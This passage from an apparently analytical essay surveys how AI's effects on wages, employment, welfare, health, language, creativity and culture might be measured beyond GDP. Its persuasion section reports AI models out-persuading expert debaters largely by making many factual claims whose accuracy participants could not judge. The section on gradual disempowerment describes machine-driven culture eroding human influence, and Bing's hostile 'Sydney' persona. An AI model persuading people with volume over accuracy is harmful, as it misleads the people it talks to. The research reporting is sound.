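| Doubles | Rises | Unclear |
| More than doubles | Rises | Rises |

Many people expect wages to collapse because a robot could do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell replies that the electricity would then be very valuable, so the owner of the power plant would charge a lot for it. The argument that wages will collapse works for a single occupation, but it holds for the whole economy only if there are decreasing returns. He considers the middle row of the table a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's.

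The table treats all workers as alike and all machines as alike, so that row doesn't show that wages are safe. If machines can replace most people perfectly but still make a few people more productive, pay may fall for almost everyone. Owners of capital also choose what to invest in. If robots that work alone improve much faster than the tools people use, investors will put their money into robots, and workers will be left with hardly any tools and produce very little. In Trammell's example, wages then fall towards zero. If both kinds of equipment improve equally fast, wages rise. Trammell takes no position on which outcome is more likely, though one commenter, Matthew Barnett, thinks it fairly plausible that wages will eventually fall below what people need to live on.

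A forecaster can't treat either falling or rising wages as a reliable sign of advanced AI, partly because average pay can change even when nobody gets a rise or a cut. If a firm employs ten juniors at $50,000 and ten seniors at $100,000, and doesn't replace five juniors who leave, its average salary rises from $75,000 to about $83,000.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is a better candidate, because it falls under full automation in almost every model. Coyle and Poquiz point out that when a driverless taxi replaces a driver, income moves from the driver to the company that owns the technology. Tritsaris simulated an economy in which automation and knowledge both grow, and found that wages and labour's share could move largely independently. The share depended mostly on capital per worker, while wages rose with the stock of knowledge. This result comes from one model,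 but it is consistent with Trammell's claim that pay can rise while labour's share falls.

Forces other than AI can also lower labor's share of income. Coyle and Poquiz report that it has fallen significantly in the United States and Britain since the 1950s, though it has been steadier in recent decades. A small further decline would therefore be weak evidence of AI's impact, but a fall from 60% to 20% would be hard to explain any other way. Machines would have to be doing much of the world's work by then, so this test is more useful for confirming a transformation than for warning of one. It is also a weak indicator of poverty, since Trammell expects most people to live mainly on investments or redistribution after full automation.

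### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence so far concerns a small part of the workforce. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from the American company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do.

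After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs therefore fell by 19% relative to the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

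Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but didn't dismiss more of them. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people used the chatbot Claude mainly to have a task done for them. Where they used it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising. Base pay hardly changed, even for people who stayed in their jobs or had just started, so the mix of juniors and seniors isn't hiding a large change. (Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the highly exposed jobs.)

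Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and report several reasons for doubt. Exposed occupations boomed relative to others during the pandemic, so part of the later decline reversed that boom. They calculate that the gap between the most and least exposed groups has moved by about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, of which 13 reversed the boom and 17 went beyond it. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the decline, from 18% to 9%, but may also remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge taught at college.

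A larger worry is that the result may not hold nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only about 2 in a large government survey, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey explain some of the difference.

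### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners who work from home, so they prefer experienced people. The jobs people can do at home are mostly the same ones AI can help with. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77.

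One study covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Analysed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior, comparing occupations with exposure well above average to those well below it. When both were included in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also went on to hire relatively fewer beginners.

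The timing supports explanations other than AI. The economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. According to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, recent graduates already had a higher unemployment rate than other working-age people just before the pandemic, and the gap widened from early 2021.

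In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data, however, adjusting for remote work reduces the estimate only from 18% to 15%, and the same pattern appears among jobs that people can't do at home. The results may differ partly because Lambert and Schindler identified hires from online CVs and judged seniority partly by position, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age.

Because occupations' exposure to AI is so similar to their exposure to remote work, any calculation that separates the two effects depends heavily on the few occupations where they differ. Receptionists and bank tellers are highly exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, while family therapists can work from home but are less exposed to AI. Job prospects should be worsening for young receptionists if AI is the main cause, and for young therapists if remote work is.

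Remote work and AI may also act together. Deming argues that remote work put routine office tasks into a form machines could read, which prepared the way for AI. A manager who has spent two years sending a junior analyst written instructions and receiving spreadsheets can send the same instructions to a chatbot. In that case, the decline can't be divided cleanly between the two causes. Remote work probably explains the start of the decline better than AI does, but it doesn't obviously explain why the payroll gap was still widening in mid-2026. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025 and concern only how firms choose between juniors and seniors, so they don't rule out other effects of AI on employment.

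### How many firms use AI

AI can't explain much of what happened to hiring in 2023 if few firms were using it that year. Employ America reports that only 3.7% of firms in the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey said they used AI in September 2023. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys of workers in which the share who use AI approaches half. Both results can be right, because a large firm counts only once in a survey of firms but employs thousands of people, and some employees use chatbots without telling their managers.

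The Census series also has a break because the bureau changed its question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes. If a bureau first asks whether firms use AI to make their products and later asks whether they use it for anything, the share rises even if no firm has changed what it does. Comparisons are safer within one version of the question. Figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show adoption rising from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question. Comparing 22% with the 3.7% of 2023 would mix real growth with the effect of the new wording.

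Coyle and Poquiz raise a more basic objection: surveys of this kind record whether a firm uses AI, but not how much or for what. They compare two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, in which 20% and 19% of firms said they were using or testing AI. A bakery that once asked a chatbot for a slogan and an insurer that lets AI settle its claims would both count as users. If every such bakery came to use AI as extensively as the insurer, measured adoption would stay at about 20% despite a large change in the economy.

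### Occupations that change under the same name

Employment figures by occupation can miss changes in the work people do. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of a news organisation where AI drafts routine articles and a smaller group of editors checks them. The British classification gives journalists and newspaper editors the same code. If 20 reporters and 5 editors become 25 people who all check machine-written articles, statisticians record no change. If the organisation keeps only 10 of them, statisticians record a 60% fall in that occupation, but not that the remaining 10 have a different job.

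New kinds of work are also hard to find in the figures. People who build or run AI systems belong to many occupations, so official data can't identify them. Even the ADP study uses a 2010 list of occupations. Job titles were also missing for about 30% of its sample, though the researchers filled in many of the gaps from the same workers' records in other months.

Any estimate of AI's effect on an occupation also depends on how researchers rate the occupation's exposure to AI. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a study of unemployment that used five such ratings. Three showed no detectable difference between more and less exposed workers, and the other two showed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. The ADP result depended less on the choice of rating, since young workers in exposed jobs fell behind under five alternative ratings.

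Coyle and Poquiz would like labour surveys to record what tasks people do, how long they spend on each and what technology they use. Such surveys could detect the change in the newsroom before anyone lost a job. But they are expensive, and existing time-use surveys are infrequent and not very detailed.

### Early signs and their causes

Payroll data can show a change in hiring within a couple of months, even for groups too small to affect national totals much. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. NACE's *The Impact of AI on the Early Career Labor Market* cites a Dallas Fed estimate that if every job lost by young people in the most exposed occupations had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. GDP might not change at all, since a firm that produces the same reports with fewer beginners adds as much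 to output as before.

Early labour data may make AI look worse for workers than it turns out to be. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses show up before job creation. A bank can stop recruiting graduates this month, but the firms that might employ them in new kinds of work may not exist yet.

The data are much weaker evidence about causes. ADP hides the identity of its client firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check which ones used AI. They compared states instead, and found the steepest fall for exposed young workers, about 19%, in the states that used Claude most for their size. That is consistent with an effect of AI, but those states may differ from the others in many ways, including how many people work from home. Knowing which firms used AI wouldn't settle the cause either, because a manager who had already decided to hire fewer people might buy AI to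 help the remaining staff cope, and the AI would then appear to have caused the cut. Payroll records could quickly settle a forecasting question about the employment of young people in exposed jobs, as long as the question didn't also require AI to be the cause.

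## Changes in quality of life that output does not show

Employment figures can show that someone has stopped working, but not whether she is better off. That depends on her quality of life, which researchers define in at least three ways. Some follow the economist Amartya Sen and ask what people are able to do and be, including whether they can live a long life, learn to read or take part in politics. Others ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Many economists ask how much consumption people would give up to get something else, such as an extra year of life or a shorter working week.

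These definitions can give different results for the same person. A woman who loses the use of her legs may report, a few years later, that she is about as satisfied as before. But she can do less than she once could, and she might give up half her income to walk again.

In 2009, a commission that the French president had set up under Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi published a report on why output is a poor measure of welfare. It gave the example of traffic jams, which can raise GDP because drivers burn more petrol, even though they make drivers' lives worse. The commission urged governments to shift emphasis from measuring production to measuring people's well-being. Several measures of well-being already existed, so anyone who defends economic tests by saying that quality of life has no comparable measures has to show that the existing ones don't work.

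### Indices and surveys

The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI) is the closest to Sen's definition. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, explain that it puts income, life expectancy and literacy on scales from zero to one and then averages them. (Newer versions use years of schooling instead of literacy.)

The choice of scale determines how much each part counts. Suppose the scale for life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, so an extra year adds 1/65 to the score. If the scale ran to 100 instead, an extra year would add 1/80. Longer life would then count about a fifth less relative to income, even though people valued it just as much. The economist Martin Ravallion criticises such "mashup indices" for being arbitrary. The top of the scale could matter a great deal with advanced AI. If scores are capped at one, a treatment that raised life expectancy from 85 to 110 would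 not raise the index.

Surveys of life satisfaction let respondents decide how much each part of their lives counts. A typical survey asks them to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average is easy to publish and forecast. But the scale stops at 10, and people may judge their lives by what they are used to. Someone who answers 7 both before and after AI arrives may be living much better but giving the same answer because their expectations have risen.

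At any given time, richer people tend to report more satisfaction than poorer people, but the economist Richard Easterlin found that a country's average satisfaction doesn't rise much as it gets richer over the long run. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* interprets Easterlin's research more optimistically, but accepts that income raises satisfaction less than one might expect. If Easterlin is right, an economy could pass every growth threshold that forecasters have proposed while satisfaction stayed flat. A forecaster would then have to decide whether people were no better off, or were better off but had raised their standards.

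### Putting a value on long life, leisure and equality

Economists have tried to express quality of life in terms of consumption since at least 1972, when William Nordhaus and James Tobin added the value of leisure and housework to consumption and subtracted the drawbacks of city life. Jones and Klenow go further by imagining a person who will live her whole life in some country but doesn't know how rich she will be, how much she will work or how long she will live. They ask what share of American consumption would make life in the United States as attractive to her as life in that country.

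In the simplest version of their index, that share, λ, is given by

ln λ = *u* × (*e* − *e*₀)/*e*₀ + ln(*c*/*c*₀) + (*f* − *f*₀) − ½(*V* − *V*₀)

Here *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption, *f* is the value of free time, and *V* is the variance of the logarithm of consumption, which is higher in less equal countries. The subscript 0 marks the American figures. The value of a year of life in the other country is *u*, and Jones and Klenow set its scale so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million.

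They compare France and the United States around 2005 using household surveys and a more detailed formula. The table converts their results into running totals, starting from French income per person.

| Adjustment | United States | France | French total so far (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (income only) | | | 67 |
| Life expectancy | 77.4 years | 80.1 years | 78 |
| Share of income consumed | 90% | 79% | 67 |
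| Hours worked per person per year | 877 | 535 | 73 |
| Inequality of consumption (standard deviation of its logarithm) | 0.54 | 0.42 | 81 |
| Inequality of hours worked (standard deviation) | 1,091 | 747 | 92 |

France therefore looks a third poorer than the United States by income but only 8% worse off by this index. Russia's income per person was 37% of the American level, but its welfare was only 21%, mainly because life expectancy was 67.

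Across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, the index and GDP per head have a correlation of 0.98, which supports the argument for using economic figures. But the two typically differ by about 35%. The correlation is still high because incomes in the sample differ more than 64-fold, so even a large gap hardly changes the ranking. The gap matters more in a forecast about a single country, where 35% is as much as the economy would gain in ten years of 3% growth. The index also grew faster than income between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, averaging 3.1% a year compared with 2.1%, and longer lives account for most of the difference.

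Jones and Klenow apply one set of preferences to everyone, and their index leaves out non-fatal illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. A government could therefore use AI to watch all its citizens without changing the index.

### A measure that needs no price index

Trammell points out that the HDI and Jones and Klenow's index are path dependent, as real GDP is, because they use real income or real consumption. Adding consumer surplus, as GDP-B does, would not remove this path dependence. Life expectancy by itself and reported satisfaction don't have this problem, since neither depends on prices.

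Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose a measure that does not use real consumption. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists usually estimate from how much pay workers give up for safer jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 less a year for jobs where the risk of death is lower by 1 in 10,000, together they give up $10 million to prevent one death.

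When this value doubles, either life has become twice as good or an extra dollar matters half as much. Interest rates help to separate the two. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year but could earn 5% on savings will save until she expects an extra dollar to matter about 4% less next year. The growth of lifetime utility is therefore

growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of time preference − interest rate

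Trammell and Jones estimate that the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024. With an interest rate of 4.7% and time preference of 1%, this implies that lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or almost sevenfold over the period. A different estimate of the value of a life gives a fivefold rise. The usual method, which calculates utility from consumption using a fixed formula, gives only about a doubling. Inflation doesn't affect the new measure, because it tends to raise the growth in the value of a life and the interest rate by the same amount. In principle, the measure also covers new products, a better climate and greater freedom, since all of these make life more valuable to people.

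However, the estimates are fragile. A one-point error in the interest rate changes measured growth by one point a year. Trammell and Jones assume a rate one point above that on US Treasury bills. If the right rate is four points above, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even with their preferred assumptions, estimated lifetime utility fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, although Americans were living longer and consuming more. A change in the data may be part of the reason. The figures up to 1980 come from a consistent study of young men, and Trammell had warned in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that little could be learned by joining them to the value of a statistical life that the government uses today.

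The value people put on safety can also change for reasons unrelated to how good life is. Trammell suggests that people may have become more averse to death because fewer of them believe in heaven, or may have learned how dangerous some jobs are. AI could also make the measure harder to use. If machines did all the dangerous jobs, economists could no longer compare the pay for dangerous and safe ones. Economists can in theory use the measure to put a number on welfare without real GDP, but no one could use it to settle a bet on AI.

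### A cheap cure

Suppose AI helps researchers design a drug that costs almost nothing to make and cures a common group of cancers. Life expectancy in one country rises from 80 to 84, and the country no longer needs treatments that used to cost 2% of GDP. Recorded output may fall by up to 2% until the country puts the doctors and money to other uses, and then return to about its old level. A test that looked only at economic growth would show either no effect from the drug or a mild recession.

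In the French comparison, a 3.5% higher life expectancy was worth about as much as 17% more consumption. At the same rate, living 5% longer would be worth about 25% more consumption. After subtracting the lost spending on treatment, the gain is still about 22%, roughly equal to seven years of economic growth at 3% a year. The subtraction is itself doubtful, because people want chemotherapy only for what it does for their health. Jones and Klenow acknowledge a similar problem, since people consume health care largely to live longer.

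Life expectancy would rise soon after the cure came into use, because statisticians calculate it from the current year's death rates at each age. Average life satisfaction might hardly change, because a survey reaches only people who are alive and doesn't count the years they have gained. If the drug cured a painful disease that was never fatal, a satisfaction survey might show the improvement, but life expectancy would not.

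A gain in health about as valuable as economic growth would not be unusual. American life expectancy rose from under 50 to 77 during the twentieth century, while average incomes rose about sevenfold. In *Life and growth*, Jones recounts how Nordhaus asked his friends whether they would prefer the health care of 2000 with the income of 1900, or the reverse. From their answers and other evidence, Nordhaus concluded that the two changes were about equally valuable. Trammell and Jones mention the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died in 1836 of an infection that no amount of the goods then on sale could have cured.

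A rich country might choose slower growth. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, shows that under standard preferences the value of life may rise faster than consumption. If it does, people come to prefer safety to extra growth, and the best growth rate may be well below the fastest possible one. Slow growth after advanced AI arrives could then mean that people are using AI to live longer. Trammell doubts that the preference for safety must keep getting stronger, because new products can give people new reasons to want money.

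### Growth that goes to a few people

An economy can also pass a growth test while most people become worse off. Suppose 100 people each consume $40,000 a year, and AI raises total output by half over seven years. That is about 6% a year, which meets the contest entry's threshold if seven years counts as lasting. The table compares three ways of dividing the gain.

The third column uses the average logarithm of consumption, as Jones and Klenow do to allow for inequality. The last column multiplies output per person by one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026) bases an index on this product.

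| Who gets the gain | Output | Welfare by average logarithm | Output adjusted by the Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | +50% | +50% | +50% |
| Five people get all of it | +50% | +13% | +2.5% |
| Five people get all of it, and the other 95 also lose 15% | +50% | −2% | −12% |

The last case meets the growth test even though 95 out of 100 people have become poorer. The ordinary HDI would rise too, since it uses average income. Both adjusted measures show that things have got worse, but by different amounts. They differ because they build in different views of how much inequality matters, and more data could not settle which view is right.

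Kandasamy applies the index to the G7 countries and finds that it has fallen further behind GDP since 2022, without claiming that AI is the cause. However, the calculation divides GDP per head, already adjusted for inflation, by consumer prices, so it removes inflation twice. Kandasamy replies that the two price indices cover different goods, but that is a reason to replace one with the other, not to use both. The American Gini coefficient rose only from 40.0 to 41.8 on a scale of 100 over the period, which by itself would lower the index by 3%. Most of the American gap must therefore come from the second price adjustment, which may also explain much of the widening after 2022, when inflation was high.

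### Free time and the loss of work

Jones and Klenow's index counts all time outside paid work as leisure or work at home. If a woman's paid hours fall from 40 a week to none, the index records a gain in free time whether she chose to retire or her employer dismissed her. Her lost pay lowers the index, but if the state replaced her wage in full, the index would show her as better off.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that besides income, work gives people a daily structure, an identity, companionship, status and skills, and that a society which automates jobs must replace each of these. The paper offers no data. Research cited in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) links job loss to poorer health, lower self-esteem and a greater chance of divorce and suicide.

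O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether machines are likely to take the jobs people dislike. They compared 417 occupations' exposure to automation with workers' ratings of how satisfying and meaningful their jobs were. The jobs most exposed in estimates from 2013 tended to be the least satisfying. That relationship had weakened or even reversed in estimates from 2023, which included teaching and therapy among the exposed jobs.

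Different researchers made the two sets of estimates, so some of the change may come from their methods. Exposure to AI also doesn't necessarily mean replacement. A therapist, for example, might enjoy her job more if AI wrote her notes. O'Neill and colleagues believe that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. That doesn't invalidate the analysis, but it makes independent checks more valuable. Even so, if AI replaced satisfying work, people could lose something that wouldn't show up in their wages or hours.

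### Experiments with AI companions

Companion chatbots offer a more direct test of AI's effect on quality of life. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) reports that some earlier studies found these chatbots ease loneliness and distress, while another linked heavy use to lower well-being, especially among people with little support offline. Most of these studies relied on interviews and surveys.

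In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned participants either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results for 183 participants. Compared with the games, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. People who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

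The researchers chose who got the chatbot, so the result can't be due to lonely people being more interested in companions. But the trial had fewer than 200 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect, and it lasted only three weeks, while some users spend years with a companion. Many participants may also never have wanted a companion.

A longer study found a less reassuring pattern but had no control group. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and about a year later surveyed them again, when only 439 (37%) responded. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, and users' reduced contact with other people seemed to account for it. The researchers adjusted statistically for the people who dropped out, but that adjustment relies on assumptions about them. Also, users whose lives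 were already getting worse may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to the chatbot, in which case the chatbot didn't cause the decline.

### Measurement and attribution

The main difficulty with health and stated satisfaction is working out which changes AI caused. Governments already publish life expectancy, and survey organisations publish average satisfaction, but neither figure shows why it changed. A drug trial could show the medical benefit of the cheap cure, but a forecaster would still have to guess when researchers would have found the drug without AI. If they would have found it five years later, only the benefits of those five years are due to AI.

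Trials can establish a cause, but only for one product and a limited time. The effects they find may also be too small to show up in national averages. Suppose AI companions lower life satisfaction by half a point out of ten among the 5% of adults who use them. The national average would fall by 0.025 points. If people's answers typically differ from the average by about two points, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.12 points. It could not detect the change, even though millions of people might be less satisfied.

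However, the difficulty of showing that AI caused a change is no reason to prefer output as a measure. Growth tests avoid this problem by setting a threshold so high that other explanations become unlikely. Forecasters could do the same with health by asking whether world life expectancy will rise by ten years within a decade, more than three times as fast as it rose in the United States during the twentieth century. Recovery from a war or pandemic could produce a false positive in either test, so forecasters should count only increases above the previous peak in life expectancy.

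Meaningful work is harder to measure, because few countries regularly ask people whether their work matters to them. Quality of life as a whole is also hard to reduce to a single score. Forecasters who accepted every figure in the French comparison could still disagree about how much consumption a year of life is worth, and so about whether the French were worse off than the Americans.

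## Changes in culture and whether they can be measured

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect how they behave. This includes recipes, swear words and beliefs about the afterlife, as well as books, music and art. No single figure could cover all of it, but researchers can separately study the works people make and enjoy, the language they use, the beliefs and norms they hold, and the people or machines that pass these on.

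### How machines take part

Brinkmann and colleagues compare culture to biological evolution. Ideas vary, people pass them on, and some become more common than others. AI can now contribute at every stage. An image generator produces new variants, a chatbot passes on what it learned from human writing, and a recommender system selects which songs or posts people see.

The board game Go is an early example. Professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but they improved suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players copied some of AlphaGo's strategies and also began to play moves that neither people nor AlphaGo had tried before. GDP would reflect these changes only if people spent more on lessons or tournaments.

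A strategy found by a machine can also persist among people after contact with the machine ends. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes an experiment in which successive generations of players learned a task from earlier players, some of whom were machines. The machines had found a counterintuitive strategy that people rarely discovered on their own. In groups with machines in the first generation, every human in the last generation had learned from a machine, directly or through other people, and most of these groups had adopted the strategy.

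### Words that chatbots favour

Words are easy to count, so language offers some of the clearest evidence that people pick up culture from AI. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase" much more than people did. "Delve" soon became more common in scientific abstracts, but scientists may have been pasting in ChatGPT's sentences. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines unscripted speech. The study, since extended to April 2026, covers 824,634 podcast episodes.

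Researchers estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed a similar path before its release. In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common than this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was just over 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the rise was clear for only 13.

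Use of "delve" then fell, and in the last six months of the data it was 35% below the estimate in the general sample. By then many people knew the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. The fall may itself be an effect of AI, if speakers dropped the word to avoid sounding like a chatbot. Anyone who compared only 2022 with 2026 would find a decline and might conclude that chatbots had no influence, although "boast" and "meticulous" were still more common than expected.

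Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Because the synonyms were randomly assigned, the chatbot clearly caused the difference, but a single session can't show how long the habit lasts.

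None of this would appear in GDP, because a podcast earns the same from advertisers whether its host says "delve" or "explore". The change in wording may not matter much either. Yakura and colleagues worry that ways of thinking could spread the same way, but a change in vocabulary doesn't show that beliefs have changed.

### Better stories that resemble one another

AI can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Compared with stories by people who worked alone, stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which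 included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and almost zero for the most creative.

To compare the stories, Doshi and Hauser used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Access to AI ideas made a story 0.7 to 0.9 points more similar to the average of the others, on a 100-point scale. Scores for stories people wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range.

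Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as essays by GPT-4. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that working with AI reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations, or 0.66 when one extreme result was excluded. Six experiments is a small number, and *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing work covers only a few combinations of tasks, tools and users.

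The loss of variety also depends on how people use the tools. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by drawing the ideas from ten different AI personas, and the stories were as varied as the ones people wrote alone. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had people invent metaphors in English. The metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them. When people thought of their own and AI only helped to explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before, although the explanations became more similar in style.

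Dong and Yakura found that, without AI, non-native speakers of English produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. When the writers used ideas from AI, Dong and Yakura could no longer detect a difference, though they couldn't rule out that the gap had narrowed by chance. Raters preferred the metaphors based on AI's ideas, so each writer has a reason to take ideas from AI, even though this use of AI reduces variety most.

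GDP could rise even as stories became more alike, because readers who like each book better may buy more of them. If a million readers each buy a $10 novel, the accounts record $10 million whether the novels tell a thousand different stories or slight variations on ten. Dong and Yakura argue that innovation depends on varied ideas, so a loss of variety might eventually slow growth, but this wouldn't show in the growth figures until long after the stories had converged.

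### Persuasion and what people believe

AI can also change beliefs directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

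The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. After 43 of the debaters trained against the AI that beat them, the gap was still 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

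Speed seems to make AI more persuasive because it lets AI make more factual claims, about 37 in a conversation compared with 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling which were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

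When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The researchers also paid participants to stay and listen to a stranger, which rarely happens outside a study.

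A change of opinion adds nothing to GDP, even if it later helps someone win political power. The donations would barely change GDP either, since they mostly move spending from the donor to the charity.

### Culture that no longer depends on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could leave people with little influence over their own culture even if no AI system tried to seize power. Ideas have always needed people to remember and repeat them. Useful ideas, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, tended to spread because they helped the communities that held them. Destructive ideas could do only limited damage because they died out with the communities they destroyed. If machines can create, spread and select ideas without people, an idea could keep spreading even while it harms everyone who holds it.

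AI could also speed up the process. Societies took decades to learn to be wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds. Software that tests millions of slogans might find harmful ones faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data. Other companies' models later reproduced the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

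In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more ways than ever to make and share their art but little influence over the states they live in. In the extreme version, machines produce culture mostly for one another and people can't follow it. The economy might grow rapidly throughout, which would make the loss harder to notice.

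*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is questionable, since a society whose institutions were failing might also stop building data centres. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that a tradition can persist because people independently reshape ideas in similar ways, even if nobody copies or selects anything. If so, people would also keep reshaping machine-made culture towards forms that suit human minds. The decline in the use of "delve" is modest evidence that people can resist AI's influence once they notice it.

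Before AI, harmful customs could destroy the societies that practised them, which limited how long those customs lasted. This protection was also weaker than Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs. Foot-binding, for example, lasted for centuries in China without destroying Chinese society. They accept that the protection was imperfect, but the weaker it was, the less people would lose if AI removed it.

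Culture shapes what people want, so it might stop serving them even if they still chose what to read and watch and were pleased with it. Someone who grew up with machine-made entertainment, for example, might be perfectly content with it. Kulveit and colleagues have described a way that culture could stop serving people, but the experiments on language, stories and persuasion support only the much weaker claim that AI can influence culture.

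### Measures without an agreed threshold

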